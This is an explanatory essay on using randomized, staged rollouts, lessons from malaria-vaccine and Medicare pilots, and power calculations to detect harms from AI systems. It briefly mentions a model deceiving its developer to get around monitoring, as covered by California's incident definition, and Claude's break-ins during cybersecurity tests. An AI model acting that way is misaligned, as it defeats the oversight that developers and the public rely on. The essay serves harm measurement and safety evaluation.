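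Choosing early users at random has limited value for measuring misuse, because an attacker can open many accounts. If a developer gives a new model to a random 1% of accounts, someone with 300 accounts has a 95% chance of getting at least one into the sample (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). An early stage may contain too little misuse because attackers are waiting for general release, or it may contain misuse whose victims are spread across the groups with and without the new model. The developer therefore needs other evidence on misuse, especially from people it pays to attack the safeguards, and it needs to keep measuring after general release, when the remaining attackers arrive.

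Sampling can't estimate the risk of a single catastrophe. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, the disease would reach the comparison group too. The relevant sample size is the number of years the world has had such systems, not the number of people who have used them safely. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 26%. (This figure comes from the exact formula because 3/*n* is too rough for such a small *n*.) The systems would also have changed several times in those ten years.

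A rollout can still test some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, such as whether the filters block dangerous requests and how fast staff respond when one gets through. For the other steps, the decision has to depend on tests of what the model can do and arguments about how people might use it.

### Warning signs and near misses

When a severe harm is too rare to count, a developer may count something more common that tends to come before it. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint and may, for example, use cholesterol levels as a surrogate for heart attacks. For an AI system, a developer might use the number of conversations that a classifier flags for suicidal thoughts as a surrogate for self-harm.

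*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a set of guidelines for medical trials, describes two kinds of evidence that would validate a surrogate. Across individuals, the surrogate should be strongly associated with the outcome that matters. Across trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate should be strongly correlated with its effect on that outcome. In the chatbot example, the developer would have to show both that users with flagged conversations are more likely to end up in hospital and that updates which increase or reduce flagged conversations change hospital admissions in the same direction. Showing the second takes a series of randomized rollouts with hospital data on both groups, and developers have published almost no such studies.

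Medical researchers have learned to insist on evidence from trials because surrogates that looked convincing have failed badly. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a known warning sign. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* recounts two trials, in 1989 and 1992, which showed that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* reports that fluoride made bones denser but led to more fractures, and that hormone therapy after menopause improved blood fats but increased heart attacks.

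AI warning signs could fail in similar ways. An update might reduce flagged conversations because users in distress no longer confide in the chatbot, or because the chatbot answers them in words the classifier doesn't recognize. A more sensitive classifier would raise the count even if harm hadn't changed. Once a developer uses a measure to decide on releases, its staff have a reason to train the model to do well on that measure, as OpenAI did with users' ratings.

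Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, are another possible substitute. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how US nuclear regulators require reports of many events that could be early steps toward a large accident, even if nothing came close to going wrong. It proposes something similar for AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. The EU's definition of a serious incident mostly covers harm that has already happened. California's definition is broader in one respect, since it includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

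A count of near misses is a poor basis for estimating the probability of an AI disaster. In the 1930s the safety researcher Herbert Heinrich proposed, from insurance data, that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* describes the pyramid based on these ratios, a later version with different layers and ratios, and criticism of the original. Even if a fixed ratio held for falls in a factory, there would be no reason to expect the same one for AI. A developer that halves its near misses may have removed only the causes of minor harms, without addressing the causes of serious ones.

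Near misses are more useful for learning how something goes wrong than for estimating how often it does. Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests revealed a configuration error that Anthropic could fix, regardless of what they imply about the chance of something worse.

### The malaria vaccine pilot

The World Health Organization (WHO) designed a regional rollout of RTS,S, the first licensed malaria vaccine, to check for particular harms. In an earlier trial in Africa, researchers had given 8,922 children aged 5 to 17 months either RTS,S or another vaccine as a control. RTS,S reduced malaria, but the safety data contained three unexplained signals.

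The RTS,S group was twice as large as the control group. Meningitis, a dangerous infection around the brain, affected 21 children who got RTS,S and one in the control group, so the rate was 10.5 times as high with RTS,S. Cerebral malaria, in which the disease affects the brain, occurred in 43 children with RTS,S and 10 without, about twice the rate. Among girls, 67 died with RTS,S and 17 without, also about twice the rate, while vaccinated boys died slightly less often than boys in the control group.

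Guerra Mendoza, Garric and colleagues (2019), in *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children*, thought that the meningitis and cerebral malaria signals were probably due to chance. The team included staff of GSK, the vaccine's maker, but it had good arguments. The meningitis cases did not cluster at any particular time after vaccination, and younger infants in the same trial had no excess of meningitis. The researchers had also not planned to analyze cerebral malaria or deaths by sex, and anyone who looks at enough outcomes will find some imbalances by chance. Still, the vaccine was meant for millions of healthy children, so more certainty was needed, and WHO recommended a large pilot before any wider use.

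Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began vaccinating against malaria in 2019. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) describes how the health ministries divided the pilot regions into 158 clusters, 66 in Ghana and 46 in each of the other countries. Each cluster had about 100,000 people and 4,000 births a year. Half the clusters introduced the vaccine at once and half waited. A statistician helped draw up possible allocations in which the two halves had similar malaria rates, vaccination coverage and numbers of clinics, and a community representative in each country picked one at random.

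The investigators could not rely on existing records, because many children die at home and many hospitals could not tell meningitis from cerebral malaria. They arranged for local people to report child deaths throughout the pilot regions and sent interviewers to the families. In 18 hospitals they trained staff and supplied kits for lumbar punctures, which collect the spinal fluid doctors need to diagnose meningitis. They did this in both groups of clusters. Even so, only 62% of children with suspected meningitis had a lumbar puncture in the first two years.

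The analysis resembled difference-in-differences but used ratios instead of subtraction. It used deaths among children too old or too young for the vaccine to measure how the areas differed for other reasons. By April 2021, 4,419 of these ineligible children had died in the vaccine areas and 4,031 in the comparison areas, which indicates that children in the vaccine areas faced a higher risk of death regardless of the vaccine. Without that information, the deaths among children of eligible age, 2,386 in the vaccine areas and 2,362 in the comparison areas (excluding injuries), would look like no benefit.

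(2,386 ÷ 4,419) ÷ (2,362 ÷ 4,031) ≈ 0.92

After weighting the three countries, Asante and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.02), or 7% fewer deaths.

The investigators also had to work out how large each signal would look in the pilot if it was real, since not every child in the vaccine areas got the vaccine and a few in the comparison areas did. *Statistical report, RTS,S/AS01 Malaria Vaccine Pilot Evaluation (MVPE)* (Milligan and Fogelson, 2024) gives the method. In Ghana's vaccine areas, vaccinated children accounted for 69% of the observation time among children of eligible age. If the vaccine multiplied the risk of meningitis by 10.5, the average risk among eligible children there would be 0.69 × 10.5 + 0.31, or about 7.6 times normal. In the comparison areas, where the share was 5.6%, it would be about 1.5 times normal. Dividing 7.6 by 1.5, and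 allowing for a few vaccinated children outside the eligible ages, reduces the 10.5-fold risk to a ratio of 3.9 between the areas.

Because the investigators knew the size of each signal, they could estimate how many cases would give them a 90% chance of detecting it if it was real: 90 cases of meningitis, 400 of cerebral malaria and 2,000 deaths. They expected to reach these numbers after about 24 months if they combined the three countries, and planned the main safety analysis for that point. By then, 652,673 children had received at least one dose.

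The table gives the risk with the vaccine divided by the risk without it, so 1 means no effect. For deaths, it gives the ratio for girls divided by the ratio for boys. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Signal | Earlier trial | Expected in the pilot if real | Pilot, to April 2021 | Pilot, after 46 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 10.5 | 3.7 | 0.63 (0.22–1.79) | 0.98 (0.63–1.51) |
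| Cerebral malaria | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.03 (0.61–1.74) | 0.94 (0.63–1.38) |
| Girls' deaths relative to boys' | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.03 (0.88–1.21) | 1.04 (0.93–1.15) |

The results for meningitis and girls' deaths were clearly inconsistent with the earlier signals. The result for cerebral malaria was less certain. In 2021 its confidence interval still included the expected ratio of 1.6. By the end the interval excluded 1.6, but the earlier trial's estimate was itself imprecise, and a test that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is reassuring but doesn't quite rule out the signal.

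WHO had agreed in 2019 that a wider recommendation would be justified if the safety concerns were satisfactorily resolved and the data on severe malaria and deaths were consistent with a benefit. WHO did not require proof that the vaccine saved lives, which would take until the end of the pilot. In the first two years, hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 32% among children old enough to have had three doses. On October 6, 2021, WHO recommended the vaccine for children in areas with moderate or high malaria transmission. By March 2026, 25 countries had introduced a malaria vaccine, according to *Status of Malaria Vaccine Introduction*.

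The comparison areas did not get the vaccine until between November 2022 and March 2023, so the investigators could follow both groups for 46 months. Over that whole period, the reduction in severe malaria shrank to 22%, while deaths from all causes except injury were 13% lower (95% confidence interval 2.7% to 22%). If the vaccine would have cut deaths in the comparison areas by the same 13%, introducing it there at the start would have prevented about 800 of the 6,286 deaths among children old enough for three doses. In 2019, however, nobody knew that the vaccine reduced deaths, there was some reason to fear that it killed girls, and there were not enough doses for everyone in any case.

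An AI developer could copy much of this design. The unease of OpenAI's expert testers about GPT-4o was some evidence of a problem, but nobody turned it into a specific outcome with an expected size. A small randomized trial before release could identify the outcome and estimate its size, as the earlier vaccine trial did. Without such a trial, the developer can choose the smallest increase in harm that would change its decision and plan the rollout to detect an increase of that size.

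Two of the pilot's other measures are worth copying. Asante and colleagues counted hospital admissions for conditions that a malaria vaccine shouldn't affect, and found almost no difference between the areas (a ratio of 1.04). A clear difference would have suggested that the comparison was flawed. For an AI system that might increase online fraud, burglary rates could provide the same check. The investigators also counted deaths from nearly every cause, which could have revealed a fatal side effect that nobody had thought to list. Tracking total fraud losses, or all emergency admissions for mental illness, would give an AI developer some of the same protection, although a small new harm could easily go undetected in totals that large.

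## Choosing who receives the system first

Once designers have chosen which outcomes to measure, they can give the system first to volunteers, to sites they pick themselves, or to sites drawn by lot. A Medicare pilot on hip and knee replacements offers unusually good evidence on how to choose. CMS first selected hospitals by lottery and required them to take part, but less than two years later it let many of them leave, so researchers could see what hospitals did when they had no choice and then which ones chose to stay.

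### The joint-replacement lottery

Medicare covered almost half a million hip and knee replacements in 2014. It paid the hospital a fixed amount for each stay and paid other providers separately, including surgeons, nursing facilities and home nurses. A hospital therefore had little financial reason to care whether a patient spent weeks in a nursing facility or went straight home.

In April 2016 CMS began Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement (CJR), which gave each hospital a target price covering the stay and the next 90 days of care. Everyone billed as before, and at the end of the year CMS compared each hospital's average bill with its target. If the average was lower and the hospital met a quality standard, CMS paid it the difference, up to a limit. From the second year, a hospital whose average was higher had to pay CMS.

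CMS chose metropolitan areas by lottery and required nearly all eligible hospitals in them to take part. It started with 388 areas and excluded 192, mostly because they had too few operations. It sorted the other 196 into eight groups by population and past spending, then drew lots within each group, which put 75 areas in the pilot and 121 in the comparison group. Areas with the highest past spending had a 45% chance of selection, and those with the lowest had 30%. These unequal odds don't bias the comparison if evaluators account for them, for example by comparing areas within the same group.

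Some papers count 67 pilot areas and 104 comparison areas instead, because CMS changed its rules after the draw. The original rules had overlooked some hospitals and doctors who were joining an older, voluntary pilot. CMS corrected this by dropping eight of the 75 pilot areas but kept the comparison areas that would have failed the same test, so the two groups no longer matched.

Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement*, dealt with this by comparing all 196 areas as the lottery had assigned them, then scaling up the difference to allow for the eight that never took part. CMS later identified 17 comparison areas that would also have failed the new test. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary Regulation*, removed all 25, which left 67 program areas and 104 comparison areas. Either method is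 reasonable, but comparing the 67 program areas with the original 121 comparison areas would not have been. CMS could have avoided the problem by deciding which areas were eligible before the lottery.

The table gives the two teams' estimates. The first-year figures cover operations from April to mid-September 2016, and the two-year figures continue to mid-September 2017. The two-year dollar amounts also include what patients owed, so they are not directly comparable with the first-year amounts.

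| Outcome per operation | First year: comparison areas | First year: effect of CJR | Two years: comparison areas | Two years: effect of CJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients sent to a nursing or rehabilitation facility | 33.7% | −2.9 points | 31.3% | −3.4 points |
| Total bills | $22,872 | −$453 | $25,294 | −$790 |
| Cost after bonuses and penalties | $22,872 | +$234 | $25,294 | +$40 |
| Patients with complications | 1.2% | 0.0 points | 1.1% | +0.1 points |

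Stays at nursing and rehabilitation facilities fell by a statistically significant amount in both periods. Bills also fell significantly over the two years, but the first-year fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Medicare had no detectable savings because the bonuses roughly cancelled out the lower bills. Neither team found a clear effect on complications.

Before the pilot, 2.6% of patients in the pilot areas died within 90 days. The death rate then fell slightly in both groups of areas. After adjustment, it fell by 0.06 percentage points more in the pilot areas, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 points fewer deaths to 0.1 points more. CJR is therefore unlikely to have caused more than about one extra death per 1,000 operations. The data don't show whether patients who went home sooner were in more pain, though patients in both groups reported similar improvement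 in surveys.

CJR saved about 2% in its first year, while Finkelstein and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 4%, 14% and 21% from hospitals that had volunteered for similar payments. Some of the gap may come from CJR's incentives, which were at first about a quarter the size of those in the earlier joint-replacement pilot. But the volunteers may also have had lower costs to begin with, or been better at cutting them.

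### What happened when hospitals could leave

In September 2016, 179 members of Congress signed a letter complaining that compulsory participation was unethical and unauthorized. Representative Tom Price, who had led the effort, soon became health secretary. In December 2017 CMS made CJR voluntary in 33 of the 67 areas and cancelled two other planned compulsory pilots. Hospitals in the 33 areas had one chance to opt back in, and about a quarter (73 of 279) did.

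Einav and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a hospital might stay. In selection on levels, it stays because its bills are already below the target, so it collects a bonus without changing anything. In selection on slopes, it stays because it can cut its bills a lot. (The slope here is the size of the hospital's response to the new payments.) In their model, a hospital joins if

(*b* − λ) + ω/2 > 0

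where *b* is the target price, λ is the hospital's average bill under the old rules and ω is the amount it would cut. The model halves ω because the effort of cutting costs uses up half of what the hospital saves. The full equation they estimated also allows for other influences on the decision, such as a reluctance to change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two hospitals both have a target of $25,000 per operation. The first already bills $24,000, so it would gain $1,000 per operation by joining without cutting anything. The second bills $27,000 and would cut $2,000 if it joined, but joining would still cost it $1,000 per operation (−2,000 + 1,000). So only the first hospital joins, even though the second is the one that would cut its bills.

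Selection on levels was strong in the real data. Before CJR began, the hospitals that later stayed billed an average of $26,146 per operation, $1,630 less than those that later left. The evidence for selection on slopes was weaker. While participation was compulsory, CJR reduced bills by $791 at the hospitals that later stayed and by $665 at those that later left, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the hospitals that stayed cut their bills for nursing and rehabilitation facilities by $518, compared with $176 at those that left, and this difference is borderline significant.

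In the model, the level of a hospital's bills mattered more than how much CJR cut them because levels varied far more between hospitals. For hospitals in the areas that became voluntary, Einav and colleagues estimate that bills would have averaged about $25,000 without CJR, with a standard deviation of about $4,500 between hospitals. They estimate that CJR cut bills by about $250 on average, with a standard deviation of about $600. CMS set different targets for different hospitals, but this removed only about half the variation in levels. The $250 estimate depends on the model's assumptions and covers only these areas. For all hospitals, the same model gives $485, still below the $790 from the lottery comparison.

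An evaluator who compared stayers with leavers would start with a gap of $1,630, about twice the effect found using the lottery. Difference-in-differences would remove that gap if it would otherwise have stayed constant. But it can't make volunteers representative, so even a perfect estimate for the hospitals that stayed might be wrong for the three-quarters that left.

The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. In *Selection and Causal Effects in Voluntary Programs*, Gupta, Martinez and Navathe studied an earlier voluntary pilot of the same kind of payment for surgery. They separated the effect of the payments from hospitals' choices about joining by using quirks in the pilot's rules that affected participation for reasons unrelated to a hospital's costs. Hospitals responded very differently to the payments, but those that would save most were no more likely to join. Even without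 the pilot, the volunteers' costs would have differed from other hospitals' in a direction the researchers did not expect, so difference-in-differences underestimated the savings.

If an AI developer gives a system to volunteers first, they may differ from other users in ways that distort the harm it measures. Schools that volunteer for a chatbot might have attentive teachers who would notice if a pupil became dependent on it, in which case the first stage would understate the harm. Or they might be struggling schools willing to try anything, and the first stage would overstate the harm because their pupils are more vulnerable. Unless the developer chooses schools by lottery, it can only guess which effect is larger.

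Hand-picking the sites doesn't solve this problem, and it also lets the organizer's own reasons, which are often unwritten, affect who is chosen. For example, Anthropic favored organizations with strong security teams when it chose Glasswing partners. A developer that needs certain kinds of sites can write down its requirements, list every site that meets them and draw lots from the list. CMS's choice of the 33 voluntary areas shows why written rules help. The agency picked the areas with the lowest past spending, using figures from before the lottery, so Einav and colleagues could apply the same rule to the comparison areas and identify the half that matched.

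### Why most pilots still take volunteers

CMS officials told GAO that using volunteers may be appropriate when a payment method hasn't been tested enough to justify requiring it, or when the agency is confident that selection won't bias the results. The first reason makes sense for an early test, when the organizer mainly wants to know whether the system works at all. The second is harder to accept, because an organizer can rarely know in advance who will volunteer and why.

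Volunteers can also leave. GAO reviewed 18 completed pilots with final evaluations and found that dropout rates among participating health care organizations ranged from 0% to 78%. Common reasons were actual or expected losses, paperwork, mergers and moves to another pilot. In several pilots, the organizations that left tended to be smaller. If the organizations with the worst results leave each year and the evaluator counts only those that remain, the pilot's results will appear to improve even if no organization does better.

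The Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM), one of CMS's new mandatory pilots, began in January 2026 and extends CJR's approach to several kinds of surgery. CMS again chose geographic areas at random and required hospitals in those areas to take part.

An AI developer usually can't make anyone use its product, but it can control who has access. It can ask for volunteers, accept twice as many as it needs and give the system to a random half. The two halves then differ only by chance, so the comparison is fair, although the result applies only to the sort of people who volunteer. OpenAI could do this in the "alpha" testing it planned after the GPT-4o update. At a later stage, the developer can draw from all its customers, not just volunteers.

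### Deciding what the comparison group has

The comparison group for an AI system usually has access to other AI, which may be the developer's previous version, a rival's product or both. The developer should choose which alternative to compare against before randomly selecting who receives the new system first, because each comparison measures a different effect.

| What the comparison group has | What the comparison measures | When it is useful |
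|---|---|---|
| The previous version | Harm added by the update | Deciding whether to reverse an update |
| Whatever rival products people choose | Harm added by this release, given what is already on sale | Deciding whether to release a new product |
| No AI | Harm caused by using AI at all | Decisions by a school, hospital or government |

If a new model and its rivals are equally good at writing scam messages, comparing its users with the rivals' users will show no added harm, even if AI as a whole has greatly increased fraud. That result is correct if the developer wants to know whether the new model adds harm beyond its rivals, but a government would be badly misled if it took the result as evidence that AI doesn't increase fraud.

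### Choosing the unit and drawing the lots

The developer also has to decide whether to assign individual accounts or whole groups, such as classes, companies and towns. Individual assignment is more precise and works well when the harm is limited to the user, as it mostly would be if a chatbot made its users lonelier. It works badly when people share the system or its effects. If half the programmers in a company have an AI agent that writes faulty code, the other half will be working with that code too.

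CMS assigned whole areas partly for such reasons, since CJR also changed the care of some patients it didn't cover. Assigning areas also made it harder for doctors to send costly patients to a hospital outside the pilot, because the nearest other hospitals were usually in it too. Einav and colleagues cite evidence that doctors in a different, voluntary pilot moved patients between hospitals to earn more. They found no clear sign of this in CJR, even after hospitals in the same area could make different choices about taking part.

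The developer groups the units by whatever predicts the harm, such as past fraud losses, and draws lots within each group. It should publish the procedure in advance so that outsiders can check it. Finkelstein and colleagues simulated CMS's published procedure and confirmed that it could have produced the assignment CMS announced.

Baseline data should come from before the announcement. CMS named the CJR areas in July 2015, nine months before payments changed, and some hospitals may have started preparing right away. Both teams therefore left out 2015 and used earlier years as the baseline. Companies that know they will get an AI agent in six months might stop hiring now, and a baseline taken after that would miss some of the job losses.

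### Staggered start dates

Many developers will want everyone to have the system eventually. A stepped-wedge design allows this while keeping a comparison group for most of the rollout. Clusters start at different times, in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group for those that have started. With 100 towns, for example, a developer could add 20 randomly chosen towns every three months. The malaria vaccine pilot was a simple version with two start dates.

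Because more towns have the system as time passes, anything else that changes over time can look like its effect. Analysts commonly handle this with a two-way fixed-effects regression, which gives every town its own baseline and every period its own adjustment, then estimates one average effect for the system. This works if the effect is the same from the first day on, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the effect grows.

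Suppose a chatbot makes people easier to defraud, and more so the longer they use it. It adds 10 fraud complaints per town in the first month of use and 30 in the second, and nothing else changes. Half the towns get it in month 2 and the rest in month 3.

| Complaints per town | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early towns | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Late towns | 100 | 100 | 110 |

With these data, the regression's estimate is the average of two comparisons. From month 1 to month 2, it compares the early towns with late towns that are still waiting:

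(110 − 100) − (100 − 100) = 10

From month 2 to month 3, it compares the late towns, which have just started, with early towns that already have the chatbot:

(110 − 100) − (130 − 110) = −10

The average is zero, so the regression estimate is zero even though every town with the chatbot has more fraud. The error comes from the second comparison, which treats the early towns' growing harm as the normal trend and subtracts it from the harm in the late towns. If the chatbot added 40 complaints in its second month instead of 30, the estimate would be −5, and the chatbot would seem to prevent fraud.

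Einav and colleagues report that CJR's effects appeared immediately and then changed little, so it would have been fair to assume a constant effect there. That assumption is much less safe for dependence, lost skills or misuse by people who are still learning what a system can do.

The remedy is to compare each group only with towns that have not yet started, and to estimate the effect separately for each month of use. In the example, this correctly gives an effect of 10 for the first month of use. It gives no estimate for the second, because every town has started by month 3.

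If the developer updates the chatbot in month 3, the early towns' rise from 110 to 130 might come from longer use or from the update. If the developer can't keep one version fixed throughout, it can release updates to the towns in a random order too.

### Keeping a holdout

A holdout reveals slow harms and also provides the comparison group that would otherwise be missing in month 3. If some randomly chosen towns still had no chatbot, and still had 100 complaints, the developer could see that the harm had reached 30 extra complaints after two months of use.

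The holdout can be small. With a million users assigned individually, a 10% holdout gives a margin of error about 1.7 times as wide as an even split would, but makes a fifth as many people wait. A 1% holdout gives a margin five times as wide as an even split would. The developer can also rotate people out of the holdout so that nobody waits for years, but then the holdout can't measure the effects of using the system for longer than each person's wait.

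A holdout can become unrepresentative over time because new customers were never randomly assigned and some people leave when they tire of waiting. The developer can randomly assign new customers as they join. It should also use outside records to keep measuring people who leave either group, since some may have closed their accounts because the chatbot harmed them.

### Recording assignment as well as use

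People who have access to a system don't always use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. Nearly all students (96%) tried it, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practiced, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

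The main comparison should be between everyone who was offered the system and everyone who was not, whatever they did afterwards. Comparing students who used such a tutor heavily with those who barely used it would reintroduce selection bias, because heavy users might be keener than average or might already have been struggling. To make the main comparison, the developer needs a permanent record of each person's original assignment, kept separately from the usage logs.

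The developer can then use the logs to estimate the effect of using the system. Suppose that 40% of people offered the system use it, nobody else can get it, and the offered group has two more cases of some harm per 1,000 people than the group without the offer. If the offer affects only those who take it up, all the extra cases are among that 40%, so the rate among users rises by 2 ÷ 0.4, or five per 1,000. That assumption fails if users affect non-users, for example by sending them scam messages. Finkelstein and colleagues made a similar correction for the eight areas that CMS dropped.

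### An AI tutor that lowered grades

A university trial published in October 2026 found a harm that usage logs would probably have missed. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave some students access to a tutor built into their courses and compared them with students who had no access. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in several subjects.

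Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Activity on the university's online course system fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated grade losses were larger for students whose parents had not been to college.

The tutor's usage logs alone could easily have looked encouraging, with students asking questions and getting explanations. An instructor whose class did worse than last year's could have blamed a weaker class or a harder exam. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that instructors everywhere are already trying out AI in their own ways, but that their choices are related to who they are and what they teach. The random assignment separates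 the tutor's effect from those differences.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Across all courses, including those without a matching section, grades fell by an estimated 0.29 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. With only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could have shifted the result. Some of the fall in online activity may be harmless if students asked the tutor things they would otherwise have looked up. Unless the university blocked other chatbots, students without the tutor could still use them, so the trial measured the effect of adding this tutor, not the effect of AI in general.

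Other tutors have had better results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested tools that instructors had designed for their own classes, including quizzes that made students explain their reasoning before moving on, and tutors that withheld final answers. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the university trial with a study by one of the same researchers, whose results hinted that a little math practice with AI might help struggling middle schoolers. These differences suggest that a tutor's design and the students who use it strongly affect its results. A developer therefore can't rely on a trial of a different product, and a university that had seen only the favorable results might have introduced the harmful tutor everywhere.

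### Is a lottery fair?

The members of Congress who called CJR unethical objected to forcing hospitals into a pilot. Critics of an AI lottery are more likely to object to keeping people out, since those who lose the draw miss any benefits the system has.

Some people have to wait in any staged rollout, and a lottery is one way to decide who. Without one, the developer's largest customers usually go first, or the people who hear about the system soonest, and it's hard to see why that would be fairer. Governments sometimes use lotteries for the sake of fairness when there isn't enough of something for everyone. Oregon used one to expand Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, and researchers later used the same lottery to measure the insurance's effects.

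It's also often unclear whether people lose anything by waiting. The students without Liu's tutor, for example, appear to have been better off. A developer that already knew its system did more good than harm would have less need for a comparison group, but before release it usually has only forecasts.

A lottery can still take need into account. CMS gave areas with high spending better odds, and a developer could do the same for hospitals with the longest waiting lists. If a system is very likely to save a particular person's life, that person should get it without entering the draw, and evaluators should leave such people out of both groups. To do this fairly, evaluators have to apply the same test of need to everyone before the draw.

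The objection is strongest against long holdouts. Once the evidence shows a large benefit, withholding the system mainly serves the researchers, and the waiting group should get it. A developer that plans a year-long holdout should therefore state in advance what evidence would end it sooner.

Choosing recipients by lottery does not solve the problem of consent. CMS did not ask hip and knee patients whether they wanted to be in CJR, and an ethics board let researchers study their bills without their consent. Skipping consent is easier to defend for a change in how hospitals get paid than for an AI system that might manipulate people or help someone attack them. The people whom users might harm can't consent to the trial, even if the users do, and a lottery among towns decides which residents face the new risk first. Those residents have a reasonable claim to know about the trial, to have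 somewhere to report harm and to be compensated if they are harmed.

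## Calculating the smallest harm a rollout can detect

A lottery makes the comparison between two groups fair, but the result can still be too imprecise to reveal a harm. To check for this before anyone gets the system, designers can calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the rollout would probably detect. If a harm of that size would be unacceptable, they need more areas, better data or a longer stage, all of which are easier to arrange before release than afterwards.

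### False alarms, misses and power

Even if a new chatbot has no effect on fraud, complaints will rise slightly more or slightly less in the towns that have it than in the towns that don't, because complaints vary for many reasons. Evaluators therefore treat a difference as real only if it is larger than chance would usually produce. They can still find an effect that doesn't exist (a false alarm, or type I error) or fail to find one that does (a miss, or type II error).

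The significance level is the rate of false alarms that evaluators accept when there is no effect, usually 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, so they accept a 20% chance of missing the effect. Those settings make sense in drug testing, when the aim is to avoid recommending a drug that doesn't work. They are harder to defend in a search for harm, because a miss can send a harmful system to everybody, while a false alarm delays a harmless one.

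The minimum detectable effect depends on the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. At the 5% level, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect were that large, about half of all estimates would be too small to be significant. For 80% of estimates to be significant, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger.

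minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

With a 10% significance level, which Medicare's evaluators often use, the multiplier falls to about 2.5. A developer who kept the 5% level but wanted only a 5% chance of missing a real harm would need a multiplier of 3.6.

### Why areas count for more than people

A developer with millions of users would get a tiny standard error if it assigned each user separately, the harm was common and users didn't affect one another. But when a lottery assigns whole areas, as in the kidney pilot, the thousandth person in a town adds much less information than the first person in a new town.

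The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) measures how alike people in a cluster are. It is the share of all the variation in an outcome that lies between clusters and not within them. At zero, neighbors are no more alike than strangers. At one, everybody in an area has the same outcome. Evaluators use it to calculate the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate (the square of its standard error). With *m* people in each cluster:

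design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

The *m* − 1 is there because each person shares the area's luck with that many others. Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide the same information. For 100 areas of 1,000 people and an ICC of 0.01:

1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99

100,000 ÷ 10.99 ≈ 9,100

So 100,000 people give about as much information as 9,100 independent people. Making the areas larger barely helps, because the design effect grows almost as fast as the number of people. The effective sample size can never exceed the number of areas divided by the ICC, which here is 100 ÷ 0.01, or 10,000.

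| Areas | People per area | Total people | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 9,100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 9,900 |
| 100 | 1 million | 100 million | just under 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 50,300 |

The same 100,000 people are worth more than five times as much in 1,000 small areas as in 100 larger ones.

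The ICC is often far below 0.01 for uncommon harms, but even a correlation that small can matter when areas are large. Suppose a harm affects 1% of people on average, and its rate varies between areas with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The ICC is then only about 0.0001, but in areas of 100,000 people the design effect is about 11.

The arithmetic also explains why the kidney pilot could still be evaluated after a third of its patients moved to private plans. Assuming an ICC of 0.01, their departure reduced the information by only about 4%, because the number of regions stayed the same.

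### What the kidney pilot could detect

*Treatment Patterns and Characteristics of Dialysis Facilities Randomly Assigned to the Medicare End-Stage Renal Disease Treatment Choices Model* calls the pilot the largest randomized trial of payment reform in US history. In 2024 it had 2,387 dialysis facilities and 3,131 clinicians, according to CMS's *End-Stage Renal Disease (ESRD) Treatment Choices (ETC) Model at a Glance*. Its statistical power depends more on the number of regions (95) than on the number of patients (142,000).

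Negrusa and colleagues calculated the smallest change the evaluation could detect with 80% power at the 10% significance level. For home dialysis, it was 1.9 percentage points, or about 1,100 people in an average month. That is about a sixth of the 12% of patients who were on home dialysis before the pilot. By this calculation, the evaluators would probably have missed an effect if the pilot had moved only several hundred people onto home dialysis.

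The minimum detectable effect was larger for smaller groups of patients, at 3.4 points for Hispanic patients and 6.8 points for rural patients. If rural patients started near the average, their use of home dialysis would have had to rise by more than half before the evaluators could expect to detect the change.

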